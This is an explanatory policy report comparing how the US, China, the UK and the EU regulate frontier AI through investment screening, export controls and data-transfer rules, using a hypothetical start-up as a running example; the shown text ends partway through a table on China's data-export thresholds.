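# Regulating Frontier AI by Capability or by Transaction: Investment Screening, Data Rules and Foreign Investment

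## What do states regulate when they regulate a deal, a data transfer or an AI capability?

Governments regulate advanced artificial intelligence (AI) in two broad ways. They review particular cross-border dealings, such as a foreign company's purchase of an AI start-up or a transfer of personal data abroad. They also write rules for any AI system that passes some test of power, regardless of who owns it or whether it is for sale. The United States and China use both methods, and in October 2026 they proposed to revise them in opposite directions. On 16 October, China's commerce and science ministries proposed requiring export licences for the core technology of very large AI models. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) covers the draft in detail. Six days later, the US Treasury proposed removing computing-power tests from its rules on American investment in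 foreign AI companies and banning almost all such investment in the listed countries, according to the law firm Holland & Knight's client alert *No Quantum Of Solace* (2026).

Both governments have frontier AI projects in mind. A frontier AI project is an organised effort to build or run AI systems close to the most capable in the world, including its people, models, data and computing power. "Frontier" is a relative term. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) applies it to the most capable foundation models, which are general-purpose models that take a great deal of data and computing power to produce and can be used in many different applications.

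### An imaginary start-up

Suppose a start-up, Larkfield, has sixty employees and a language model that summarises hospital records. In one month, a foreign technology company offers to buy a fifth of its shares, a laboratory abroad asks for patient records so it can check the model's summaries, and a foreign hospital chain asks for a copy of the model to run on its own machines. That same month, Larkfield rents enough chips to train a successor that may be among the best models in the world.

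A government could regulate something different at each of these points: who owns the company, which data leave the country, which technology the company hands over, or how capable its models are.

Much of the law depends on what the hospital chain requested. Training a model means adjusting an enormous set of numbers, called the model weights, until the output is good. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) defines a model as only the trained numbers and their architecture. Whoever holds the weights can run the model. A customer who uses an API, a connection over the internet to the company's own computers, gets the model's answers but never receives the weights, as Shivam (2026) explains in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*. Larkfield could cut off an API customer tomorrow, but it has no reliable way to take back a file of weights.

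The rented chips matter because of training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Lawmakers use training compute as a rough stand-in for capability and write it in powers of ten, so 10²⁶ FLOP is a one followed by 26 zeros.

### Rules on deals

A transaction-based rule applies when a particular deal takes place, such as an acquisition, a minority investment, a licence or a sale.

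Inbound screening is a government's review of foreign investment in domestic companies. In the United States, an interagency body called the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) conducts it. The Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of U.S. Outbound Investment to China* (2026) notes that CFIUS reviews only a small subset of foreign investments, mostly mergers and acquisitions that could give a foreigner control. A 2018 law strengthened CFIUS's powers over firms with critical technologies, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data. CFIUS might therefore be as interested in an American Larkfield's patient records as in its model.

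Outbound screening limits what a government's own citizens and companies may invest abroad. In the American rule now in force, the Treasury Department expresses concern about both the money and what tends to come with an American investor, including managerial help, contacts with talent, market access and prestige. "Screening" is a slightly misleading word for the American programme, since no official approves deals one by one. The investor has to work out whether a deal is prohibited, requires notice or falls outside the rule, and must send any notice within 30 days after the deal closes. Investors cannot plead ignorance if they avoided asking questions, because Treasury judges knowledge by what "a reasonable and diligent inquiry" would have turned up. Some members of Congress wanted case-by-case review, nicknamed a "reverse CFIUS", but the law that Congress passed in December 2025 kept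 the two tiers of prohibition and notice.

Export control covers what a company hands over. A government lists goods or technologies and either bans their export or requires a licence for it. China's technology catalogue has a "prohibited" part and a "restricted" part. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) reports that the October draft would add 40 entries, 23 of them in AI. The draft would ban the export of 14 of the 40 and require a licence for the other 26.

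Under China's export rules, a model is exported when restricted technology moves from inside China to outside, according to a commerce ministry statement that the technology news site IT之家 reprinted in *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026). Installing a restricted model on machines abroad would generally count as an export, but serving foreign customers through an API, an app or a website would not. If Larkfield were Chinese and its model were restricted, the hospital chain could receive the summaries without a licence, but not the model's weights.

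### Rules on data, capability and whole categories

A data-flow rule, such as the US Justice Department's Data Security Program, applies when specified data cross a border or become accessible to a foreign person. PYMNTS's *AI Expands the National Security Rulebook for Tech* groups the program with "ownership-neutral" rules, which bind American companies when they deal with sensitive foreign partners. Larkfield could break such a rule by opening its records to a restricted laboratory, even if it had no foreign shareholders. Companies tend to build their privacy programmes around consent, but the patients' consent would not necessarily make this lawful, because national security officials care about who ends up with the data.

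A capability-based rule applies because of what an AI system can do, or because of a proxy such as training compute, model size or rank on a test. It can apply even if nothing is sold or crosses a border. Three American states have passed such laws for frontier developers, according to the policy group ARI (2026). CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* compares state and international rules and finds that most require developers to publish a safety plan, look for dangerous capabilities, reduce the risks and keep the model weights secure. Many also require developers to report incidents, within 72 hours under New York's RAISE Act. Larkfield's rented chips alone could bring it under such a law.

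ARI also reports that the Trump administration regularly prevents the release of frontier models on criteria it has not specified. Blocking a release is a much stronger power than requiring a developer to publish a plan, and without a published threshold, the developer can't tell beforehand whether it will meet the test.

There is no agreement on whether any threshold is good enough. Bommasani and colleagues call thresholds "often imperfect but necessary" and want lawmakers to be able to replace both the measure and the number when technology changes. Treasury said in its October proposal, as quoted by Holland & Knight, that no single measure is currently sufficient to identify advanced models. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) propose attaching the duties to large developers instead of to particular models or uses. The choice matters to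 Larkfield, a company of sixty people, because a compute threshold might cover its next model, while a rule for large developers might not apply to the company.

A category ban prohibits every deal in a named technology and country, whatever the capability of the system involved. The American proposal comes close to this. It would bar Americans from making a covered investment in any company in a listed country that develops an "SI system". SI stands for "super intelligence", the label that US agencies have had to use for artificial intelligence in certain documents since an executive order of September 2026, and it implies no particular level of capability. Holland & Knight reads the proposal as also treating a firm that builds a product on someone else's model as a developer. The ban would apply equally to a Chinese equivalent of Larkfield with one modest tool for hospitals and to the largest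 laboratory in Beijing.

*Defining AI Models and AI Systems* recommends that any regulation state what it covers, which actor is responsible and what triggers the duty. The table compares the types of rule on those three points and on the remedy.

| Type of rule | Trigger | When it applies | Who bears the duty | Main remedies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transaction-based: inbound screening | A foreign person buys into a domestic company | Usually before closing, sometimes after | Buyer and target | Block, set conditions, unwind |
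| Transaction-based: outbound screening (US rule in force) | A domestic investor buys into a foreign company | Before a prohibited deal; up to 30 days after a notifiable one | Investor | Block, report, unwind |
| Transaction-based: export control | Listed technology passes abroad | Before the transfer | Exporter | License, block |
| Data-flow | Specified data cross a border or become accessible to a foreign person | Before the transfer or access | Company that holds the data | Block, or allow on security conditions |
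| Capability-based | A model or its developer passes a threshold | During training, before release and in use | Developer | Report, publish a safety plan |
| Category ban (US proposal) | Any covered deal in the named technology and country | Before closing | Investor | Block, fine, unwind |

Unwinding a deal means making the parties reverse it after it is done. According to National Law Review's *Revised Outbound Investment Rule Extends Coverage to Biotech and 'Super Intelligence'* (2026), the American proposal would let Treasury compel an investor to sell and fine it up to twice the value of the transaction or $250,000 (adjusted for inflation), whichever is greater. Knowledge is harder to return than shares, so if engineers have spent six months with a new owner, or someone has copied the weights, a forced sale recovers only part of what the state wanted to protect. The point at which a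 rule applies is therefore important for AI.

### Laws that mix the types

Few laws fit only one row of the table. In most, an event determines when the law applies, and some property of the company or its technology determines how broadly it applies.

The American outbound investment rule, in force since January 2025, uses compute thresholds. Suppose Larkfield is Chinese and an American fund wants to buy shares in it directly. If Larkfield trained its model with more than 10²³ operations, the fund must notify Treasury. Above 10²⁵, the fund may not invest. The threshold for prohibition is 10²⁴ if the training data are mainly biological sequences, such as genomes. So if the model took 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, the fund would have to give notice if the data were hospital records, but could not invest if they were genomes. Some intended uses also trigger the rule, however little computation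 the training took. The rule prohibits investment in a developer of AI for military purposes and requires notice for AI meant for cybersecurity or the control of robots.

When Treasury wrote that rule in 2024, it considered covering the whole AI sector regardless of use, but decided against it because it expected a significantly greater economic impact on Americans. The October 2026 proposal would still be triggered by an American investment, but would remove the compute thresholds and the tests of use.

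China's draft export rule starts with capability. One entry covers the core technology of any AI model that reaches 10²⁶ operations, two trillion parameters (roughly, the number of its weights) or a place in the global top ten. But a change of ownership can also trigger a duty. Until the final catalogue takes effect, exporters must register transfers of the listed technologies, and under the announcement a transfer includes a foreign entity becoming the owner or actual controller of technology in China. National Law Review's *China's Proposed Biopharma and AI Technology Export Controls* (2026) notes that the duty has applied since 16 October, even to exports already under way.

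ChinaTalk interprets the ownership trigger as codifying the Manus case, in which Beijing made Meta reverse its purchase of a Chinese start-up even though the start-up had moved to Singapore. Lawyers can call this look-through review, in which officials ignore where a company is registered and ask where its technology, staff and data came from.

The same draft would also restrict models based on the data used to train them. The law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal explains in *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026) that a model offered as a service after training on China's "core data" would fall under the export prohibition, and one trained on "important data" would need a licence, with some exceptions. These restrictions would apply even if the data never left China, so Larkfield could keep every patient record on a server in Shanghai, comply with the rules on data transfers, and still need permission to export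 the weights.

### Three aims

Governments have at least three reasons for wanting such rules. One is to keep valuable technology at home. China added algorithms to its export catalogue in 2020, after the first Trump administration threatened to ban TikTok unless the app sold its American assets to a US company, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). Another is to deny technology to a rival. Congress wrote the 2025 outbound law to stop American investment from helping an adversary modernise its military and conduct surveillance. A third is to prevent dangerous systems, whoever builds them, which is the main purpose of the state laws on frontier developers. Officials often claim more than one aim for the same rule. China's commerce ministry says its draft is meant to prevent misuse and keep AI under human control, while ChinaTalk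 classes the draft's entries on frontier models as mainly protecting intellectual property.

A rule can serve one of these aims and fail another. Blocking the foreign bid for Larkfield keeps the technology at home but doesn't make the successor model, which is still in training, any safer. A safety statute might make that model less dangerous without stopping a rival state from buying the company. A ban on outbound investment denies a Chinese developer American money and contacts, but Treasury concedes that investors from other countries may replace the Americans.

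The Chinese draft also has tensions. It proposes automatic licences for open-source releases, which fits the ministry's wish to encourage sharing but makes the weights available to every rival. It exempts API access, which keeps the weights in China but still allows malicious foreign users to use a restricted model. The main protection left is the provider's ability to detect these users and close their accounts.

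## How is foreign investment in AI companies screened?

If Larkfield is American, CFIUS first has to decide whether it may review the foreign company's offer for a fifth of Larkfield's shares. That depends on the rights the buyer would get and on Larkfield's technology and data. An AI company with a highly capable model can still fall outside parts of this test. If CFIUS may review the deal, it then decides whether the deal threatens national security. At that stage officials can consider almost anything, including how capable the model is.

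CFIUS dates from 1975. The think tank CEPA traces it to the 1973 oil embargo and to fears that oil exporters would spend their "petrodollars" on American companies. The Treasury Secretary chairs it. The Congressional Research Service's *Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS)* lists eight other members, including the Attorney General, the Secretaries of Defense and Commerce, and the head of the White House science office.

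### Which deals CFIUS can review

Before 2018, CFIUS could review a deal only if it might give a foreign person control of an American business. Control means the power to decide important matters at the company, and the regulations set no minimum shareholding for it. A buyer with a fifth of Larkfield might have control if it could veto the company's budget and product plans, but probably not if it had only ordinary votes. CFIUS can review control deals in any industry, and has reviewed purchases of wind farms and steel mills.

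The 2018 Foreign Investment Risk Review Modernization Act (FIRRMA) strengthened CFIUS and extended its reviews to some minority stakes. The Congressional Research Service describes these as investments that are neither controlling nor passive in a "TID" (technology, infrastructure and data) business. Under the regulations, such a stake counts if it gives the investor access to non-public technical information, a seat or observer's place on the board, or a role, beyond voting shares, in decisions about the sensitive technology, infrastructure or data. Some investors from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom are exempt from parts of these rules.

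Larkfield would probably qualify as a TID business because of its data. Identifiable health records generally count as sensitive once a company holds them on more than a million people, which is not many for a supplier to hospitals. In 2019, CFIUS made the Chinese company Kunlun unwind its 2016 purchase of the dating app Grindr over personal data.

Most filings are voluntary, but investors file anyway because approval gives them a "safe harbour" against later intervention (The National, *US expects to introduce fast-track foreign investment next year, official says*, 2026). CFIUS staff also search for deals that nobody reported. The law firm Kirkland & Ellis (2026) warns that the staff have more tools than ever for finding these deals and may learn of a transaction after the parties have signed.

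Filing is mandatory in two situations. The first is when an investor in which a foreign government has a large holding (generally at least 49% under the regulations) buys a substantial interest in an American TID business (generally at least 25% of the votes). The second involves "critical technologies".

### Critical technology and the unlisted AI lab

Congress defined critical technologies mostly by reference to existing export control lists. These technologies include weapons on the State Department's munitions list, many of the "dual-use" items (those with both civilian and military uses) on the Commerce Department's list, some nuclear equipment, and dangerous pathogens and toxins. A companion law of 2018 also required the Commerce Department to identify "emerging and foundational" technologies, which count as critical once the department controls their export.

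Since 2020, the duty to file has also depended on whether exporting the company's technology to the investor would require an American licence. A stake in a chip designer might therefore require a filing if the buyer is Chinese but not if the buyer is British.

In January 2025, a Biden administration rule added the unpublished weights of AI models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to these lists. In May, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it in the meantime.

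A laboratory can have one of the best models in the world and still have no critical technology in the legal sense, if nothing it makes is on a control list. A private foreign investor can then buy a minority stake with a board seat and have no duty to file. CFIUS cannot review that stake unless the laboratory also holds enough sensitive data or runs listed infrastructure. It can still review a purchase that gives the investor control, because that power covers every American business. The gap is therefore in minority investments, which is how most outside money reaches AI developers.

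Some encryption software is on the Commerce Department's export-control list, so a company with an unremarkable model may still count as developing critical technology because of how it protects its customers' files. The list shows what officials have decided to license, and it can lag well behind what AI systems can do.

Once a deal is within its jurisdiction, CFIUS can examine the model itself. In June 2026, Chris Pilkerton, the Treasury official who leads the committee's work, said that AI is hard to treat as a standalone technology because it is entering almost every product (MLex, 2026). Pilkerton's examples were biotech models trained on personal data and the data centres that models run on. Treasury is building its own team of technical analysts. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Observations on the 2025 CFIUS Annual Report* (2026) expects the team to lead to closer questioning about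 AI deals and to influence the conditions that CFIUS attaches to them.

### From filing to presidential order

Parties can file a short declaration, which CFIUS assesses within 30 days, or a full notice. A notice starts a review of up to 45 days. If concerns remain, CFIUS investigates for up to 45 more days and can extend the investigation by 15 days in extraordinary circumstances. If CFIUS sends the case to the President, the President has 15 days to decide.

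In 2025, CFIUS received 347 filings (140 declarations and 207 notices). *CFIUS 2025 Annual Report*, an analysis by the law firm Wiley, reports that 51 of the declarations were mandatory and 114 of the notices went to investigation. Parties withdrew 61 notices and refiled 51 of them. Refiling restarts the clock, so a difficult case can take longer than the legal maximum. Parties abandoned seven deals after CFIUS told them it could find no conditions that would resolve its concerns.

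These cases are the exception. The U.S. Treasury reports that CFIUS cleared 67% of distinct transactions in 2025 within the first 30 or 45 days. According to Treasury's request for comment in the Federal Register (2026), CFIUS has approved more than 90% of the transactions it reviewed over the past five years.

Some approvals come with a mitigation agreement, in which the parties accept conditions that reduce the risk. For an AI company, these might deny the foreign owner access to model weights and training data, or require an American security officer. In July 2026, CFIUS published a "risk matrix" of the problems it often finds. *CFIUS Issues New Risk Matrix and Mitigation Guidance* (Tuesley, Skerry and colleagues, 2026) lists the matrix's eight categories, none of them specific to AI, which include technology transfer, cybersecurity and personal data security.

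Fifteen notices, about 7%, cleared with mitigation agreements in 2025, according to Pillsbury's *CFIUS 2025 Annual Report*. These agreements can last for years, so CFIUS monitors many more than it adds annually. It was monitoring 234 and made 40 site visits during the year, according to Mondaq's *Key Takeaways From The CFIUS Annual Report To Congress*. T-Mobile paid $60 million for breaking one, out of nearly $88 million in penalties that CFIUS assessed in 2024, according to Dechert's *2026 FDI and National Security Review*.

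Pandya (2026) argues in *A Controlling Interest* that conditions like these are a form of government control over companies. The state gains influence over directors, voting rights and access to information without owning shares, and with much less criticism than state ownership attracts. On this view, a count of blocked deals leaves out most of screening's effects, since companies also change their plans when they expect a review.

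CFIUS cannot prohibit a deal against the parties' will. Only the President can do that, and the President can also order an investor to sell a business it already owns. Pandya counts one such intervention in CFIUS's first 36 years, in 1990. Presidents have intervened in nine more deals since 2012. The targets included chipmakers, wind farms and a hotel software firm, but no developer of AI models.

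A president can change an earlier order blocking a deal. President Biden blocked Nippon Steel's purchase of U.S. Steel in January 2025, but President Trump later let it proceed under a national security agreement. A president can also order a foreign owner to give up a company it has already bought, as Trump did in July 2025 with China's Suirui Group and the American company Jupiter Systems.

### Favouring allies: the Known Investor Program

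In February 2025, Trump issued the America First Investment Policy, a memorandum that called for closer scrutiny of investment from China and an easier path for investors from allied countries that, in its words, "avoid partnering with United States foreign adversaries" (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, *Observations on the CFIUS Known Investor Program*, 2026). It also sought time limits on mitigation agreements, which had often been open-ended, and wider powers over "greenfield" investments, in which a foreigner builds a new business instead of buying one.

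The Known Investor Program is the main attempt to carry out the promise to allies. Treasury announced it in May 2025, started a pilot later that year and published draft criteria in February 2026. A foreign investor would answer a long questionnaire about its owners, managers, partners and business before it had a deal to file. CFIUS would already know the buyer, so it could spend its time on the terms of each transaction.

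To qualify under the draft, an investor must have filed at least three transactions in the past three years, with at least one reaching an acceptable outcome, and must expect to file another within twelve months. It must not be headquartered in an "adversary country", a category that includes China and Russia. The government of such a country may not appoint a director or own more than 10% of the investor, and private investors from those countries may not own more than 25%. An investor is also ineligible if any of its directors or officers is a national of an adversary country or is mainly based in one.

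The criteria for the Known Investor Program name no favoured countries, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *Treasury Seeks Public Input on CFIUS Known Investor Program* (2026), but they would still exclude many investors from friendly countries. One draft rule bars any investor that knowingly uses equipment from companies on certain American blacklists, which include Huawei. Read literally, this rule could disqualify a Gulf or European fund for using Huawei routers in its offices.

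The program was still a pilot in September 2026. Pilkerton told The National that it should start properly early in 2027 and that it would not formally change the timetable. Joining does not guarantee approval. The program assesses only the investor, and the questionnaire would be much the same for an investor buying warehouses as for one buying frontier AI companies.

### Gulf state funds

Gulf governments, whose oil money was the original reason for CFIUS, now own parts of several leading American AI developers. MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company, has stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. The AI group G42 and the sovereign wealth fund Mubadala launched it in 2024, and its chair, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is also the national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates (UAE). MGX helped lead Anthropic's $30 billion funding round in February 2026, according to the news service EnterpriseAM,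 and then joined a $65 billion round. Semafor's *UAE ups pre-IPO stake in Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic had at first ruled out money from the region, partly on national security grounds. Qatar's sovereign fund has invested in Anthropic and xAI.

The US government used to be warier of Gulf investment. In 2023, CFIUS examined Gulf funds over their ties to China and asked several to open their internal books, but they resisted, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Mideast wealth funds draw greater U.S. scrutiny over China ties*. Officials worried that technology and data reaching the UAE could end up in China. Since then, the Trump administration has sought Gulf investment and announced a $1.4 trillion technology investment framework with the UAE.

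Some Gulf investors still go through the process. The UAE was behind 18 notices in 2025, fewer than only China and Japan, according to MyChesCo's *CFIUS Handles 347 Filings as Foreign Deal Scrutiny Stays High*. But CFIUS keeps its cases confidential, so outsiders generally cannot tell whether it reviewed a particular stake in an AI developer or what conditions it set. Pandya's list of presidential interventions includes no Gulf buyer.

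The structure of these investments may explain much of this. Humain, a Saudi state-backed AI company, put $3 billion into xAI shortly before xAI merged with SpaceX. The Circuit's *Saudi Arabia’s Humain took $3 billion stake in xAI* puts the resulting stake at about 0.24% of the combined company. CFIUS has no power to review a stake that small if it comes without a board seat, access to technical information or a say in decisions. Filing becomes mandatory for a state fund at 25%, a stake that would cost about $440 billion at SpaceX's listing value of $1.77 trillion, as reported in Fortune's *Gulf states betting big on AI investment* (2026).

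Shares may also matter less than contracts. Humain agreed to build a 500-megawatt data centre with xAI, and Saudi Arabia agreed to roll out xAI's chatbot. Such contracts can give a foreign state access to computing power and influence over where it is built, but they are not investments in an American business.

Critics suspect that politics also influences screening. When Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund joined a $55 billion bid for the video game company Electronic Arts in 2025, Lawfare's *The CFIUS Review That Will Never Be* argued that a serious review was unlikely because Jared Kushner's investment firm was one of the partners. Outsiders have little means of checking this prediction because the review process is confidential.

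### The United Kingdom: from use towards activity

The UK's National Security and Investment Act took effect in January 2022. Buyers must get approval before they acquire certain stakes in companies active in any of 17 sensitive areas, including AI. The duty generally begins when a buyer's holding passes 25% of the shares or votes. It applies to British buyers as well as foreign ones, with no exemption for small companies. If a buyer skips a mandatory notification, the deal is void, as Mondaq's *The National Security And Investment Act 2021* explains.

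If Larkfield were British, an offer for a fifth of its shares would be too small to require notification. Ministers could still "call in" the deal for review if it gave the buyer material influence over the company. They can also call in some purchases of assets, which under the act include source code and algorithms, so a sale of the model alone could also be reviewed.

The UK's current definition of AI dates from 2021. The government first proposed a much broader definition, but after complaints it narrowed the scope to three uses: identifying objects, people and events; advanced robotics; and cyber security. Herbert Smith Freehills' *UK Government publishes revised sector definitions for mandatory notification* describes these as the higher-risk applications. The definition is easy to apply to a maker of facial recognition software but harder to apply to a general-purpose language model,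 which might be used for all three purposes or none, depending on the customer.

In July 2025, the UK government proposed extending its investment screening rules to development work that creates or improves AI capabilities, and dropping companies that merely use off-the-shelf tools. Some respondents thought this was still too broad and asked for computing-power thresholds. In its response, *National Security and Investment Act (Notifiable Acquisition) (Specification of Qualifying Entities) Regulations* (2026), the government promises several exclusions for routine business use and says it would narrow the main condition to entities that create or modify AI systems themselves. The response does not list computing-power thresholds among the changes.

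The test would then depend mainly on what a company does. A laboratory with a frontier model and a small firm making substantial changes to a modest one could both have to notify. The government estimated that all its proposed sector changes together would result in anywhere from about 35 more notifications a year to about 10 fewer, according to Taylor Wessing (2026), so the new wording may make the rules clearer without doing as much to reduce the burden of notifying.

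The revision needs secondary legislation, which the government had not laid before Parliament when Mondaq's review appeared. Until the revision takes effect, the 2021 definition applies. In *Under Burnham, Investment Screening Remains Hard to Predict* (RUSI, September 2026), Dan Spacie writes that it is also uncertain which capabilities a government concerned with sovereignty will decide Britain must control.

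Britain rarely blocks or imposes conditions on the investments it screens. In the year to March 2026, the government received 1,324 notifications and issued nine final orders, eight of which allowed the deal with conditions. It cleared 95.6% of the notifications it reviewed without further action, according to the Cabinet Office's *Investment screening powers protect national security and support growth* (2026). Chinese-linked buyers made up a small share of notifications but about a third of call-ins and final orders.

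### The European Union: a capability test inside a deal rule

In June 2026, the EU adopted a new investment screening law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1386*, which applies from 17 January 2028. Under the earlier regulation, from 2019, member states exchanged information about foreign investments, but some had no screening system. The new regulation requires every member state to have a screening system and sets a minimum list of targets that foreign investors need prior authorisation to buy into.

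The list includes any company in the EU that "conducts research in or develops" either of two groups of AI technologies. The first is general-purpose AI models, or systems based on them, that are suitable for developing space or defence applications. The second is general-purpose models "with systemic risk", as defined in the EU's AI Act, and systems based on them. A model meets that definition if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and it is presumed to do so if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations.

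Europe screens investments by transaction, but its rule includes a capability threshold, so how powerful a model is helps determine whether an investor must wait for permission. For the first group, the rule also considers how the AI could be used. Both groups include only companies that research or develop AI, not those that only use it.

The phrase "systems based on such models" could extend the rule to many more companies than the frontier laboratories. If a European Larkfield trained no model of its own but built its hospital product on a large American model with systemic risk, then on a plain reading it would be developing a system based on such a model. A foreign buyer would need authorisation, even though another company developed the underlying capability. "Suitable" for defence is also vague. A general-purpose model can help an army write software or analyse images as easily as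 it can help a hospital, so national authorities will have to decide how much suitability is enough.

The regulation covers investments that give a foreigner "effective participation in the management or control" of the company, including those made through an EU subsidiary that a foreigner controls. It does not cover purely financial holdings. Authorities have 45 days for a first review and may then open a longer investigation. If a foreign government owns the investor, as with a Gulf sovereign wealth fund, the host country must notify the other member states and the European Commission. They can object, but the host country makes the decision.

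Member states may screen more than the minimum, including greenfield projects. Their rules must not discriminate between non-EU countries, whereas American policy makes investment easier for allies. Officials can still consider facts about a particular investor, such as state control or a duty to share information with a foreign intelligence service.

| | United States | United Kingdom | European Union |
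|---|---|---|---|
| AI company for which filing is mandatory | One with export-controlled technology, or a TID business if a foreign state takes a large stake | One that develops AI for three listed uses; under the planned change, one that creates or modifies AI systems | One that researches or develops general-purpose AI with systemic risk or suitable for space or defence, or systems based on it |
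| Main basis of the test | Activity (work on listed technology, holding data) | Use now; activity under the planned change | Capability and possible use, combined with activity |
| Size or type of stake | Control, or a minority stake with certain rights | Generally more than 25% of shares or votes | Effective participation in management or control |
| Power over deals outside the mandatory rules | Any control deal, and non-passive stakes in TID businesses | Call-in power | Varies by country |

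### What a blocked investor can do

The leading American court case on investment screening, *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014), concerned wind farms. In 2012, Ralls, a company owned by Chinese nationals, bought four wind farm projects in Oregon, near a Navy training area. President Obama ordered it to sell them, and Ralls sued. Congress had barred courts from reviewing the President's decision in such cases, but a federal appeals court in Washington ruled that the bar did not cover a constitutional complaint about procedure. The court held that because Ralls had property at stake, the government owed it notice, access to the unclassified evidence and a chance to respond.

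The ruling gave Ralls a fairer process but did not return its wind farms or let judges decide whether they were dangerous. Ralls later settled with the government. An AI investor in the same position could demand to see the unclassified reasons for an order, though the most important evidence might well be classified. The investor could not ask a court to find that the President had misjudged the model. Pandya's description of CFIUS as "largely insulated from judicial review" still fits after *Ralls*.

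In Britain, investors and their targets can apply for judicial review, normally within 28 days, but judges defer heavily to ministers on national security. In 2024, the High Court rejected a challenge by the investment group LetterOne, which the government had forced to sell a broadband company. The EU regulation requires member states to hear the parties before imposing conditions or a prohibition, and to give them an effective judicial remedy. It allows restrictions only where there is a genuine and sufficiently serious threat to a fundamental interest of society. This gives courts more grounds to review a decision than American law does, although security remains each member state's responsibility.

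Many investment treaties give foreign investors another way to challenge a government's decision, through arbitration. The United States has no such treaty with China, the UAE, Saudi Arabia or Qatar. Many treaties also protect only existing investments, so they are of little use to a company whose purchase a government blocked.

Where a treaty applies, the wording of its security exception can decide the case. The 2012 US model treaty allows a state to take measures "that it considers necessary" for its essential security, which leaves arbitrators very little to review. The exception in the treaty between Germany and India covers restrictions only "to the extent necessary". In *Deutsche Telekom v. India* (2017), the arbitrators read that as a standard they could apply themselves, and rejected India's security defence for cancelling a satellite contract.

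World Trade Organization (WTO) rules also have security exceptions, and the EU regulation requires screening to comply with them. Only governments can bring WTO cases, so a blocked investor would have to persuade its own government to bring one.

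## How do rules on data transfers reach AI companies?

The laboratory that asked for Larkfield's patient records does not want shares, so investment screening does not apply, but rules on data transfers might. Under American law, whether they apply depends mainly on who would get access to the records. Under Chinese law, it depends on how many records would leave the country and how sensitive they are, and under European law, on how much protection they would have abroad.

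### The United States: who gets access

The Data Security Program took effect on 8 April 2025, under an executive order President Biden signed in 2024. The Justice Department calls the program's rules "effectively export controls" in its overview, *Data Security*. The rules are Part 202 of Title 28 of the federal regulations, published in full in the Federal Register as *Preventing Access to US Sensitive Personal Data and Government-Related Data* (2025). They apply to Americans and American companies in their dealings with six "countries of concern": China (including Hong Kong and Macau), Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela.

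The rules also cover dealings with "covered persons". These include companies based in one of the six countries, foreign companies at least half owned by such companies, people who live mainly in one of the six countries, and the foreign staff of all these companies. Because nationality is not the test, a Chinese engineer in an American office normally counts as a US person, and a French engineer in Paris who works for a Beijing company is a covered person.

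For most data, the program applies only above a volume threshold, counted over twelve months for each pair of parties. The thresholds are 10,000 people for health or financial data, 1,000 devices for precise location and 100 people for human genomes. Anonymised and encrypted records count too. Licata (2026), in *Closing the Front Door*, gives one reason for this. In 2019, New York Times reporters used supposedly anonymous phone locations to follow a Secret Service agent and work out where the president had been.

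An American company may not sell or license bulk data to a covered person ("data brokerage"). It also may not give a covered person access to bulk genomic data under any agreement the rule covers. Other vendor, employment and investment agreements are "restricted", which means they can go ahead if the company meets security requirements written by the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), has annual audits and keeps records for ten years.

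Suppose Larkfield is American, the laboratory is in Shanghai and the records cover 12,000 patients. If Larkfield pays the laboratory to check the summaries, the contract is a restricted vendor agreement. If the laboratory pays Larkfield for the records, the deal is prohibited. If Larkfield shares the records without any exchange of value, the transfer may fall outside the rule. In one of the rule's examples, an American researcher shares genomic data with a Chinese co-author while they write a paper, and this is not a covered transaction.

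An investment agreement becomes a restricted transaction when it gives a covered person access to bulk data. The rule exempts a passive investment only if the investor buys publicly traded shares or invests through certain kinds of fund, holds less than 10% of the company, and has no board seat or other say in how the company does business. A Chinese company that bought a fifth of Larkfield directly would not qualify for the exemption.

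Larkfield could not avoid the rule by signing a contract that bars the investor from seeing patient records. If the stake gives the investor enough influence, the rule treats the investor as having access regardless of the contract. But a start-up that holds no bulk data can take the same investment without triggering the rule, even if it is about to train one of the world's best models.

A deal is exempt from the program's requirements if CFIUS imposes its own conditions on data access and formally designates them as a "CFIUS action". If CFIUS clears the deal without such conditions, the program still applies.

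National Law Review's *Data Left on the Cutting Room Floor* puts the maximum civil fine for breaking the rule at $368,136 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater, and wilful violators can go to prison for up to 20 years. But the government has done little to enforce the rule. Licata, who helped to run the program, wrote in August 2026 that it had "largely remained inert" since the department published its guidance in April 2025. The administration's 2027 budget request included no money for the program, although the department had estimated that it would cost only about $15 million a year to run.

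Private lawyers have been more active. The rule gives individuals no right to sue, but Mayer Brown's *Cross-Border Transfers Of American Personal Information Carry Heightened Regulatory, Litigation Risks* (2026) describes class actions that rely on it indirectly. Plaintiffs argue that users cannot legally consent to data collection if the company then shares the data in breach of the program. A privacy policy that would otherwise defeat a wiretapping claim might therefore fail as a defence. An AI company could face such a claim over an advertising tracker on its website, even if the Justice Department never investigated the company.

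### China: how much leaves

China's rules apply to transfers to every foreign country. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Provisions on Promoting and Regulating Cross-border Data Flows* (2024) took effect on 22 March 2024 and loosened earlier rules that required paperwork for many routine transfers. Freshfields' *China introduces revised cross-border data transfer rules* notes that the Provisions override the older measures where the two conflict.

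A company that wants to send personal information abroad may need to pass a security assessment, sign a standard contract that uses the regulator's template, or get certification from an approved body. In the security assessment, the strictest of the three, officials examine the purpose of the transfer, the recipient and the risk to national security.

For most companies, the choice depends on how many people's information they have sent abroad since 1 January of that year:

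| People whose information leaves China | Ordinary personal information | Sensitive personal information, such as health records |
|---|---|---|
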